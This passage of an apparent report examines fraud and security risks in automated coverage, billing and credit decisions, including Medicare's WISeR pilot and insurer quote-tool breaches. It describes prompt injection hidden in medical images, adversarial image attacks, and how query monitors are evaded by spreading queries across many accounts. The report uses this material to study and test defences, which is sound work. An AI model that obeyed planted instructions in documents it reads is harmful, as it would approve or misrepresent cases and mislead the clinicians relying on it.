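The first group began well below the others, so some of its increase could come from correcting earlier under-recording, but that doesn't readily explain why it ended well above them. Transfusions in this group also rose by half, although Wennberg and colleagues call the rates relatively flat. Because they sorted hospitals by how much their anaemia codes had grown, the first group was certain to show a large increase.

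An audit at one hospital system gives stronger evidence. The share of the system's maternity admissions coded with this anaemia rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. An insurer checked maternity cases against the patients' charts and found that fewer than 20% met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The insurer stood to save money from that finding, and the published account doesn't give the number of charts reviewed or the criteria used.

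The $2.3 billion is the sum of two estimates in the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*. About $663 million is inpatient spending that "may be tied to" AI coding tools, and at least $1.67 billion is outpatient spending that "may be linked to" more aggressive coding. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), an article from a healthcare finance association, left out the "may be" and reported that AI-enabled coding "drove" the increase. The analysis by Wennberg and colleagues covers only inpatient claims, so it does not support the outpatient figure, which is more than 70% of the total.

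The evidence for a link to AI is also weak. Wennberg and colleagues observed that coding intensity rose while hospitals were adopting AI, but did not compare hospitals that used it with those that didn't. The association describes one hospital, which is not enough to show a general effect. That hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% elsewhere in the state.

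Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six health systems that had announced AI scribes, which listen to appointments and write the notes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. But the study has no comparison group, and the period it covers begins before most use of AI scribes and includes a 2021 change in the billing rules.

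A widely sold product may suggest codes that are slightly too high, and busy doctors may accept them. Trilliant Health overlooks this simpler possibility when it calls fraud an unlikely explanation because fraud would take a conspiracy among vendors or doctors at unrelated health systems.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the hospitals' explanation, which is that patients are older and sicker, simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, and coding guidelines have changed. An index of how ill hospital patients are rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But such an index is based on codes that hospitals report, so it can't show by itself whether the patients or the coding changed. The AHA also points out that insurers have been accused of upcoding too. In 2025 a congressional advisory body reported that the practice contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare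 Advantage plans.

### Fuller notes and false ones

A higher code can come from a better record, a coding error or a false record. To tell them apart, an investigator has to compare the code with the note, and the note with the patient.

| What happened | Code matches note | Note matches patient |
|---|---|---|
| A scribe records a real complication that the doctor used to leave out | Yes | Yes |
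| Coding software adds a diagnosis that the note doesn't support | No | Yes |
| A doctor or scribe records a symptom the patient doesn't have | Yes | No |

Claims data alone can't separate these cases. A chart audit can catch the second but not the third. Catching the third requires a blood test, a recording of the appointment or a conversation with the patient. Trilliant Health notes that AI scribes create a digital record of each visit, which would make such audits easier. None of the billing studies made the second comparison, so they don't show how much of the increase was false.

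Records also don't show intent. A scribe that mishears a patient can create a false record without anyone lying. Researchers can ask doctors about intent. For *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (2000), Wynia, Cummins and colleagues surveyed American physicians about three tactics for securing coverage: exaggerating how ill a patient was, changing the billing diagnosis and reporting symptoms the patient didn't have. 39% reported using at least one of them "sometimes" or more often in the previous year.

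That survey is too old to show how often doctors do this now, and some respondents may have hidden what they did. But it identifies a motive missing from the lender's threat model. A doctor may misstate the facts because they believe the patient needs the treatment and the plan is wrong to refuse it. That doctor might be scrupulous in other ways and would not look like a member of a fraud ring.

### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

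Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A private contractor in each state uses AI and clinicians to review 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

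One reason to review these services was the rise in Medicare's average spending per skin substitute service, from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process. A clinic can request approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the contractor review the bill before Medicare pays. Contractors should normally answer within three days, or two for urgent cases. A clinician must review a request before the contractor refuses it for failing Medicare's coverage criteria. After a refusal, the clinic receives a detailed explanation and can resubmit as often as it likes.

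Unlimited attempts with detailed feedback could help someone adjust a false request until it passed, so the contractor should compare each resubmission with the last one. It should ask about any symptom that appears only after a refusal, since that is harder to explain than a newly attached scan.

Clinics with good records can skip review. CMS requires at least 10 requests and sets the standard approval rate at 90%, but lets contractors accept a lower rate. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) describes a threshold of 80% in Washington. An exemption lasts at least a year. To check it, the contractor can ask for records on up to 10 claims a year, and may also use other methods. If 5% of an exempt clinic's claims were unjustified, 10 random checks would have a 40% chance of finding at least one. If 20% were unjustified, the chance would be 89%.

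### How the contractors get paid

Contractors earn money from refusals. For each prior authorisation request that they refuse, the formula is:

payment = average Medicare spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing for lack of medical need in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's score. If a treatment normally costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 10%, the contractor earns nothing for approving it, but earns $225 for refusing it with the best quality score and $202.50 with the worst.

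A contractor also earns nothing from a refusal that the clinic overturns by resubmitting the request or appealing. This protects patients whose clinics persist, but the contractor still earns money from a wrongful refusal if the clinic gives up. The quality score is a weak deterrent. A contractor with 1,000 paid refusals and the best score would earn $225,000. If its score fell to the worst possible, it could make up the loss with 112 more paid refusals.

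CMS's actuary warned that the contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot. The formula supports the warning, but an incentive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

### What the first months of records show

The digital rights group EFF obtained about 1,000 pages of CMS records through a lawsuit. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes them as evidence of widespread delays and refusals. In the first three months of the experiment, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The usual rate is one refusal in ten, but we would expect a higher rate here because CMS chose these services on suspicion of waste. Only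 a review of the refused cases could show how many refusals were wrong.

The delays are better documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days. An Ohio clinician reported waiting more than six weeks for a request's tracking number, which CMS's systems should create within 24 to 36 hours. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that Virtix acknowledged procedural problems. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson (2026) reported that letters released in October show CMS questioned four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals.

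The records contain little about how the contractors' AI works, so it is hard to tell how much of this the software caused. A hurried start may have caused much of the trouble. About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its system wasn't finished and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. Under such a policy, even a completely false request would be approved.

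HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a *JAMA* research letter in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured the pilot's effect on treatment. They compared the change in the six pilot states with the change elsewhere, which removes national trends. From January to June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't need approval, which makes another cause less likely. Neprash said the study could not show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

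### Wrongful refusal as a threat

The lender's threat model began with people who want an approval they don't deserve. A health plan's threat model also needs to include cases where a patient who meets the criteria is refused. Otherwise, every refusal would count as a success, even though the patient may go without treatment and the plan or its contractor may profit from the error.

Published figures suggest that wrongful refusals are common enough to matter. In Medicare Advantage, patients or clinics appeal 12% of refusals and win 82% of those appeals, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute. Successful appeals therefore overturn about 10% of all refusals. The share of refusals that are wrongful could be higher, because most refusals are never appealed, but it is unlikely to be as high as 82%, since people tend to appeal the strongest cases.

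In 2022, a federal inspector general reviewed requests that Medicare Advantage plans had refused and found that 13% met Medicare's rules, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 93% of doctors reported that prior authorisation had delayed care and 29% reported serious adverse events linked to the delays. The survey relies on doctors' own reports, and the association campaigns on the issue, so the results can't be used to determine the rate of harm per request.

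Defences against false requests can cause wrongful refusals. Suppose a plan receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 contain false information. A filter that catches 80% of the false requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 160 false requests and 490 honest ones. If the plan refused every flagged request, it would refuse about three honest requests for each false one. The filter should send flagged requests to a clinician instead, and the plan should count the delays to honest patients as a harm.

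CMS relies on human review to prevent wrongful refusals, but critics doubt this is enough because busy clinicians may defer to the software. A plan could have a second group of clinicians review a random sample of refusals without seeing the software's advice, and pay them the same whatever they decide. It should do the same for automatic approvals, which Sutter suggests no longer receive random checks by doctors. The two samples would show whether the system is too strict, too lenient or both.

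### Altered images and hidden instructions

In *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) cite Finlayson and colleagues (2019), who argue that fraud is already pervasive in health care and gives people a reason to deceive any algorithm that influences payment. Laboratory work on attacks against medical models began with images. Finlayson and colleagues tested models that read eye photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions, using changes too small for a person to notice.

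Amerirad and colleagues applied the idea to an insurance claim. They trained a neural network to distinguish benign from malignant tumours on 116 mammograms, rotating the images to create more examples. They used PGD, the gradient attack described earlier, to make a benign tumour look malignant, as a claimant might do to collect more money. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 69% after a very small change and to 51% after one twice as large.

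The accuracy figures combine errors in both directions, so they don't show how many benign tumours the model classified as malignant. The attack also used full access to the model. An insurer paying for cancer treatment would normally have other records, such as a biopsy, that an altered image couldn't change. The experiment is a reason not to approve treatment based on a single image, but it provides little evidence of how often such fraud would succeed.

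Language models create another weakness because they may treat text in a document as an instruction. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) placed instructions in medical images and accompanying material. All four commercial models they tested could be made to give harmful answers, and some of the instructions were easy for people to overlook. Those models are now old, and none was making coverage decisions, so a plan has to test its own system.

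### Testing requests and documents

The tests need invented patients and a separate copy of the plan's system. Two or more clinicians should agree on the correct decision for each case before testing begins. Most of the tests use pairs of requests that differ in only one way.

| Test | Change | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One code | Replace the diagnosis with a more serious one and leave the notes alone | No automatic approval, because the notes don't support the new code |
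| Wording | State the same facts briefly and then at length, or with common abbreviations | The same decision each time |
| Contradiction | Answer that the patient finished physiotherapy when the notes say they refused it | A clinician sees both statements |
| Missing evidence | Remove the document that proves one criterion | A request for that document |
| Text addressed to the software | Add a sentence to an attachment that asks for approval | The same decision as without it, plus a warning to staff |

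The team should first send each request several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same input. Otherwise, the team could mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

Suppose the team tests 500 pairs of requests, with each pair stating the same facts once plainly and once elaborately. Both versions get the same decision in 450 pairs. The software approves only the elaborate version in 40 pairs and only the plain version in 10, so wording changes the decision in 10% of pairs. If elaborate wording gave no advantage, those 50 pairs would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. A result like this would mean that clinics with an AI scribe had an advantage over those without one, even if everyone told the truth.

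The team should test text addressed to the software in every type of file the system reads, including scanned pages, because the protection may work on typed notes and fail on images. It should also check the summary that the software prepares for clinicians. An inserted sentence might leave the decision unchanged but cause the software to omit an important fact from the summary, which would mislead a clinician who read only the summary.

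In the last test, the team gives clinicians cases with a known answer and attaches a wrong recommendation from the software to some of them. If reviewers correctly approve 90% of justified requests when they see no recommendation, but only 70% when the software wrongly advises refusal, the advice has led them to refuse 20 more of every 100 justified requests. The same test with unjustified requests and wrong advice to approve would show how many of those requests the reviewers let through.

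## Attacks on live insurance quoting systems and the role of authentication

From 2020, criminals used the instant-quote tools of American car insurers to collect strangers' driving licence numbers. These are the best-documented attacks on live underwriting interfaces, because New York's attorney general and its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (DFS), investigated them and published findings.

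The thieves entered other people's details, copied the licence numbers that the tool looked up and abandoned the quotes. None of the published findings describes an attempt to change a price. The cases are therefore good evidence of how outsiders extract data from an interface, but they provide almost no evidence of how well a pricing model resists false answers.

Data thefts are also more likely than manipulated scores to become public. American companies generally have to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, and DFS gives the companies it regulates 72 hours to report a cybersecurity event. An insurer that discovers a customer understated their mileage doesn't have to notify anyone. The long list of known data thefts therefore doesn't show that they are more common than manipulated scores.

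### How quote tools gave away licence numbers

According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $14.2 Million From Car Insurance Companies* (2025), a visitor to one of these tools entered a few details, such as a full name and date of birth. The prefill function then added information from data brokers, which could include the licence numbers of other drivers in the household.

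Names and birth dates are not secret, and some sites accepted an incorrect birth date. *Despite an alert from NYS DFS, some insurance companies* (Dissent, 2021), a post on DataBreaches.net, quotes a DFS alert about criminals who entered a valid name with any date of birth and any address.

Many quoting tools hid part of the licence number on the screen, but this often didn't protect it. If the insurer's server sends the full number to the visitor's browser and the page displays only the last three digits, the visitor can read the rest with the browser's developer tools. Orrick's *NYDFS updates cybersecurity fraud alert* (2021) reports that some attackers used web-debugging tools to read numbers on their way from the data vendor to the insurer. DFS advised companies to stop displaying prefilled personal data, even if partly hidden.

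The thieves used some of the numbers to claim unemployment benefits in their victims' names. New York's labour department caught many of these claims before paying, but thousands of claimants received some money, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

DFS learned of the campaign around the end of 2020, when two insurers reported an unusual number of abandoned quotes. In January it warned about a dozen others, and six more insurers then reported attacks. Two of those six said the attackers had obtained nothing. Comparing their defences with those of the insurers that lost data would help show which controls work, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. By May 2021, Dissent had found notices that insurers had sent to more than 900,000 people.

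### GEICO: from the website to the API

GEICO, one of the largest American car insurers, closed one route and the attackers found others. The Record's *New York fines Geico, Travelers $11 million for exposed driver’s license numbers* gives this sequence:

1. In November 2020, attackers began using the prefill function on GEICO's website to collect licence numbers. More than a month passed before GEICO noticed a spike in applications that its tool had prefilled but nobody had completed.
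2. By January 2021, GEICO had introduced a measure to mask the numbers. Its security staff searched the dark web and found criminals discussing how to steal them. Some attackers bought policies and filed false claims to get at the numbers.
3. The attackers then found that they could get licence numbers through an API.
4. In February, GEICO reported the incident to the attorney general. Regulators warned the company that its systems were still exposed, but it did not recognise the traffic on its API as theft.
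5. GEICO took another month to close all the gaps.

*NYDFS settles with insurance companies over failures in their cybersecurity programs* (Pepper and Gambino, 2024) describes the API as open. It accepted a session token from the page where customers buy a policy. A session token is a string of characters that a server gives a browser so the server can recognise later requests from the same visit. The token shows that someone has opened the page, but not who they are or whose data they may see.

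Hunton's *NY AG and NYDFS Announce $11.3 Million Data Breach Settlement* identifies the second target as GEICO's quoting tool for agents. If both accounts refer to the same API, a token that anyone could get from a public page gave access to a service meant for agents.

GEICO discovered the weakness only when an attacker demanded a ransom for the stolen data. Its most recent risk assessment came from a 2018 penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's systems. The testers had not considered the personal data GEICO held, although they recommended encrypting sensitive information.

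Published counts of the victims differ because they cover different groups and periods. The attackers took 135,414 licence numbers, of which about 116,611 belonged to New Yorkers. GEICO told a state regulator in 2021 that it was notifying 131,043 people about an attack that ran from January 21 to March 1. Later findings traced the thefts back to the previous November, which may explain why GEICO's figure was 4,371 below the total. GEICO paid $4.75 million to the attorney general's office and $5 million to DFS.

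### Travelers and the agent portals

Attackers used several agents' stolen credentials to log in to Travelers' quoting portal for independent agents and generate reports that contained full licence numbers. The portal required a username and password but no multifactor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity such as a code from the agent's phone.

The attackers reached 88,858 numbers, but only 3,912 belonged to New Yorkers, so reports that give only the New York figure greatly understate the breach. It went unnoticed for more than seven months, according to Hunton's account of the settlement. If the attackers worked steadily, they collected about 400 numbers a day across several accounts, which might be hard to distinguish from the agents' ordinary work.

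Travelers began investigating in November 2021. DFS had already warned the industry about this method in a March 2021 alert on credential stuffing, in which attackers try to log in to agents' accounts with passwords stolen from other sites.

Pepper and Gambino report that Travelers was introducing multifactor authentication but had not yet enabled it on the accounts the attackers used. The company also knew that agents might be sharing logins, which their contracts prohibited. A shared login makes an intruder harder to spot because several people use the account from different places. Travelers paid $1.55 million in penalties.

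At two other insurers, the agent tools leaked far more data than the public ones. The figures for National General come from a lawsuit described in Hunton's *New York Attorney General Sues Insurance Companies Over Multiple Data Breaches*, and no court has yet confirmed them.

| Insurer | People affected through public tools | People affected through agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| National General (alleged) | About 12,000 | More than 187,000 |
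| Infinity (New Yorkers only) | About 65,000 | About 180,000 |

One possible reason is that heavy use of an agent's account attracts less attention. According to the attorney general, the companies in both cases also failed to protect the agent tools adequately. Infinity did not use multifactor authentication for its agents. National General allegedly left full licence numbers visible to agents even after discovering the attack on its public site.

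New York State alleges that anyone who entered a name and address on that site would see the full licence number of every driver identified as living at that address (Bailey, 2025, *N.Y. AG files complaint in Allstate data breach*). Allstate, which bought National General in 2021, says it fixed the problem years ago. The case has gone back to a state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Data Breach Fight With New York Returns to State Court*.

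### How the same weakness kept returning

Noblr, an online insurer that doesn't sell insurance in New York, lost about 97,635 licence numbers, 80,758 of which belonged to people in that state. Root doesn't sell insurance there either, but its quoting tool exposed the data of about 45,000 New Yorkers, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Insurer Root to Pay New York $975K Over Data Breach* (2025).

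Both companies could have stopped their tools from looking up anyone with an address in a state where they did no business. They would have lost no customers, but attackers might have got round the block by entering a false address in another state, since some insurers' tools accepted any address. Noblr paid $500,000 and has not admitted wrongdoing. Root neither admitted nor denied the findings.

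In October 2025, two New York authorities separately announced penalties against eight auto insurers for breaches that exposed the data of more than 825,000 New Yorkers. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Superintendent Harris Secures More Than $19 Million From Auto Insurance Companies* (2025) lists penalties totalling $19.1 million, and the attorney general's announcement lists penalties totalling $14.2 million. The two lists give different amounts for each company, so the penalties appear to be separate, with a combined total of about $33.3 million.

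Several of the eight insurers suffered more than one attack. Farmers was attacked three times. After the first attack, it did not identify similar weaknesses in its other tools, and attackers exploited those too. Attackers got into three quote tools at Liberty Mutual. American Family and its affiliate Midvale exposed most of their records by mistake while moving from one security system to another. They had no full inventory of the data they needed to protect and had not adequately tested the tools after the move.

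The problem continued after the original campaign. Lemonade's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to people whose licence numbers its car insurance site had probably exposed, dates the exposure from about April 2023 to April 2025. An attacker needed a person's name, date of birth and home address to make the site send that person's licence number to the attacker's browser. Lemonade found the weakness in a new version of its quote form, released to a small share of visitors in January 2025. The exposure began almost two years before that release, so the older version presumably had a similar weakness. Curley (2026), in *Lemonade Gets Final OK For $10.5M Data Breach Settlement*, reports that the case involved 190,000 people.

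### When the API returns a credit score

In April 2021, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported a case where the exposed data included the score itself. Bill Demirkapi, a student and independent security researcher, was comparing student loans when one lender's site offered to check his eligibility. He found that the page's code called an API belonging to Experian, one of the three big American credit bureaus.

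Demirkapi found that he could call the API directly without authentication. The date of birth field accepted all zeros, so he needed only a name and postal address to get a person's FICO score and up to four factors lowering it, such as high card balances.

KrebsOnSecurity tested this on one friend, with the friend's permission, and the result matched the score the friend looked up independently. People who had frozen their credit files were safe from this lookup. Experian said it had found a single instance and resolved it with the lender. Demirkapi suspected many other lenders exposed the same API, but neither his test nor Experian's statement shows how many did.

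There is no public evidence that criminals used this weakness, but it would have suited the fraud ring in the invented lender's threat model. With a list of stolen names and addresses, the ring could have looked up each person's score and applied only in the names of those most likely to be approved. It would not have needed to falsify income or copy the lender's model.

A 2025 breach at 700Credit, which supplies credit reports to car dealers, shows that authentication alone is not enough. Attackers broke into one of the company's more than 200 partners in July, according to Car Dealership Guy News' *700Credit races to contain fallout from massive data exposure* (2025). American Banker's *How hackers stole vendor data on 6 million car buyers* reports that the attackers used the partner's communication logs to learn how its system exchanged data with 700Credit and to obtain working credentials.

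Each credit application had a reference number. 700Credit's API correctly recognised the partner's account but never checked whether the application belonged to that partner, so it returned data for any valid number, including data about other companies' customers. In October the attackers sent millions of requests and collected the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of about 5.6 million people.

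### Six controls and the attacks they address

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or system may see and do. A scoring API needs both, and they require different controls.

The first control is to authenticate every caller. At the lender in the Experian case, the visitor's browser could reach the bureau directly. The browser should contact only the lender's server, which then calls the bureau with a secret key. Putting the key in the web page would not help, because visitors could read it there.

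The next control is authorisation for each record and each field. 700Credit's server needed to check on every request that the account asking for an application was the one that owned it. A quote tool should also send only the fields the visitor needs. An insurer can use a licence number on its own server to calculate a price without sending it to the browser.

Each session should also be tied to one applicant. The server would record whose quote it is and reject requests for anyone else's data in the same session. This limits the data an attacker can get with one token, but the attacker can still open a new session for each victim. A cap on new sessions would slow the attack.

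Agents and consumers need separate endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests). A token from a public page should never work on an agent's service. Agents also need multifactor login, which New York has required since November 1, 2025 for almost everyone who uses an insurer's systems (Data Protection Report, *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance*, 2026).

Finally, the insurer can mask data at the source. Its data vendor would send the last few digits of a licence number, or a reference that only the insurer's server can exchange for the full number. The full number would then never reach the browser or the agent's screen, where it could leak.

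The table compares these controls with the recorded attacks. The entries are judgements based on public descriptions, because nobody has repeated the attacks with the controls in place.

| Control | Would have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the caller | Direct lookups through the Experian API | Travelers and 700Credit, where attackers had valid credentials |
| Authorise each record and field | 700Credit, and licence theft through public quote tools | Travelers, if agents had permission to see full numbers |
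| Bind a session to one applicant | Reuse of one GEICO token for many people, if that happened | A new quote request for each victim |
| Separate agent and consumer endpoints | GEICO's API attack, if a consumer token opened an agent service | Thefts that used only public tools, or an agent's own login |
| Multifactor login | Most use of stolen passwords at Travelers and Infinity | Attacks on public tools that require no login |
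| Mask data at the source | Theft of full licence numbers through public and agent tools | Experian lookups, where the score was the intended answer |

Multifactor login protects accounts that people use, but it would not have suited 700Credit's partner, whose software logged in without a person present to enter a code. A company can instead give each partner's software a certificate that is hard to copy and accept requests only from that partner's known network addresses. An intruder inside the partner's system might still get through, so the check on each record remains necessary.

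A valid account also does not prove that its owner is honest. KrebsOnSecurity describes an identity theft service that drew its data directly from an Experian subsidiary until 2013 at the latest. The man who ran it had told the subsidiary that he was a private investigator. The subsidiary needed to check that claim before opening the account.

A genuine applicant who lies passes every control in the table. They may log in under their own name, enter a code from their own phone, request only their own quote and state an income of $60,000 instead of $50,000. Authentication ties the false statement to a real person, which makes it easier to limit repeat attempts and to pursue the applicant later, but the lender still has to verify the income.

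Prefill can weaken identity checks as well as expose data. If the invented lender shows an impostor the victim's past addresses and employer, the impostor can use them to answer another lender's security questions. The lender could instead ask applicants to type in their employer, then compare the answer with the vendor's record on its own server. Honest applicants would have a little more to type, but a mismatch could reveal an impostor or a made-up job. Some mismatches would only mean that the vendor's record was out of date.

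### Testing who can see what

These weaknesses are easier to test than a model's response to false answers, because each test usually has one correct result. For these tests, the invented lender needs two fictitious applicants, A and B, a test broker account and a separate copy of its system.

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Call every endpoint without a key or login | Refusal everywhere except the public quote form |
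| Enter all zeros as the date of birth | Rejection before any data lookup |
| Use A's session to ask for B's quote | Refusal, with no hint of whether B exists |
| Send A's session token to the broker service | Refusal |
| Use one partner's key to request another partner's application | Refusal |
| Log in as the broker from a new device with only the password | A demand for a second proof of identity |
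| Request A's quote and save the raw response and every PDF | No personal data beyond what A entered |

The last test has to examine the response itself, because a page can hide a field that the browser has already received. The tester should search every file for A's full licence number, Social Security number and employer. Finding any of them would count as a failure, even if the screen looked correct.

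The lender should repeat the whole set on every quote tool and after every change to the software or its security systems, before any real customer uses the new version. At Lemonade, almost three months passed between the limited release of the new quote form and the discovery that it exposed licence numbers.

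## Monitoring queries, inputs and outcomes

Monitoring can give a lender clues about whether an applicant's answers are true, which authentication can't establish. The lender can look for these clues while callers send queries, when their answers reach the model, and after borrowers repay or default. Clues from the first two stages arrive in time to stop a loan but are easy to misread, while repayment outcomes are more reliable but may come a year after the lender has paid out the loan.

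### Queries at suspiciously regular distances

Someone copying a model often changes the inputs in chosen steps, which can leave a pattern. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector based on this. It measures the distance from each of a client's queries to the nearest stored query that received the same answer. When queries are unrelated, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. A caller who raises income by $1,000 each time produces the same distance repeatedly, which creates a spike in the curve.

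Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards extreme values and uses the Shapiro-Wilk test to rate how well the rest fit a bell curve, with a maximum score of 1. If the score falls below a threshold, PRADA raises an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on image models. On a model that reads handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.96, PRADA caught three attacks after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries and raised no false alarms. On a model that reads traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four, but photographs taken as a car approached a sign then set off many false alarms.

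A borrower who compares several loan amounts sends a similar series of queries. PRADA also starts too late to protect a simple scoring model, because 41 queries were enough to copy the average logistic regression in the 2016 tests.

### What a caller could have learned

Another approach estimates how much of the model a caller could rebuild, regardless of the pattern of their queries. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that trains a decision tree on each user's queries and the model's answers. It then compares this tree with the owner's on past cases with known outcomes.

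The comparison uses information gain, which measures how much a tree reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose the set contains 50 repaid loans and 50 defaults, which is one bit of uncertainty per loan. The owner's tree sorts them into two groups of 50, each with 40 loans of one kind and 10 of the other, and gains 0.278 bits. The tree built from the caller's queries makes groups of 35 and 15, and gains 0.119 bits. The extraction status is:

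status = 0.119 ÷ 0.278 = 43%

The owner chooses the status that triggers a warning.

A second version of the monitor records the range of values each user has covered within each leaf of the owner's tree. Kesarwani and colleagues used it on ten simulated users, all running the tree attack described earlier. After 1,000 queries each, the most successful user had a status of 28%. Three users pooling their answers reached 51%, and five reached 69%.

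Searching for such groups takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 users can form more than eight trillion groups of five. The monitor therefore starts with the user who has learned most and keeps adding the user who contributes most to the total.

Kesarwani and colleagues used tabular data, including tax records and surveys, but gave no false-alarm rate. A broker with many varied clients would cover much of a lender's decision tree through legitimate queries and get a high status. The lender could use the status to decide when to stop returning exact scores to a partner, but a high status wouldn't be evidence of bad intent.

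### Comparing each query with stored ones

An attacker trying to get one application approved sends many similar versions of it. Stateful detection stores earlier queries and checks new ones for that similarity. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner compared each new image with the 50 most similar images from the same account. If the average distance was too small, the system raised an alarm and could close the account.

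The alarm threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. One standard attack took about 14,700 queries to fool the model, setting off 288 alarms on average. Another took about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. If the operator closed an account at every alarm, an attacker using the first method would need hundreds of accounts to produce one image that fools the model.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query, a broker who sent 1,000 honest applications would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that stateful detection systems may flag a run of similar honest queries, such as stills from a security camera. Broker applications may also resemble each other more than random photographs do.

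*Blacklight* (2020) criticised the 2019 design for clearing its history after each alarm and so catching only a small proportion of an attack's queries. A lender keeps applications anyway, so after an alarm it can still compare new ones with all the earlier ones.

Attackers have weakened query detectors by adapting to them. In a test reported in *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), the detector PRADA caught 83% to 84% of attack queries when they came from one client, but none when they were spread across 100 clients.

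Khilar looked for suspicious groups of accounts, using real chatbot conversations. When 50 accounts split a simple copying campaign between them, the group monitor detected it in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that checked one account at a time detected almost nothing. In earlier trials, 94% to 100% of the accounts flagged by the group monitor belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

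The 50 accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A fraud ring with 50 identities among a lender's 10,000 weekly applicants would make up only 0.5%. Groups of honest customers testing the chatbot from several accounts also caused false alarms, setting off the monitor in about 80% of weeks.

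Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on applications for loans, insurance or treatment, so the detection rates from images and chat are only a guide to what a lender might try.

### Drift in the answers

Input monitoring looks at what applicants say, whoever sent it. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applications in each band with an earlier period:

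PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose a tenth of all the invented lender's applicants move from the lowest income band to the middle one.

| Stated income | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| $50,000 to $59,999 | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |
| $60,000 or more | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.058 |

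*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a PSI above 0.2 as a common industry threshold for drift. The lender's PSI is well below that, although one applicant in ten has moved. About 18% of applicants would have to move before the PSI reached 0.2. If only one applicant in 200 lied, the change in the PSI would be too small to notice.

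PSI can also rise when nobody has lied, because incomes grow with inflation and an advertising campaign may attract better-paid customers. It is therefore better at detecting a large change in who applies, or a fault in the form, than at detecting fraud.

Solozobov tested PSI and three related measures on 1.37 million Lending Club loans from an 11-year period. Artificially shifting the inputs raised the PSI for features by as much as 1.84. Changing only the link between inputs and defaults necessarily left all four measures unchanged, because none of them uses loan outcomes. They would also miss a fraud ring that replaced honest applicants with fictitious ones who looked just like them. Ordinary changes over the years also pushed Solozobov's combined warning score to its maximum in later periods, so a lender would need to update the period it compares against.

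### Rows that look unusual

Anomaly detectors check whether a single application resembles past ones. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds on altered rows. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags rows that take few splits to isolate. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each row, then flags those it rebuilds badly.

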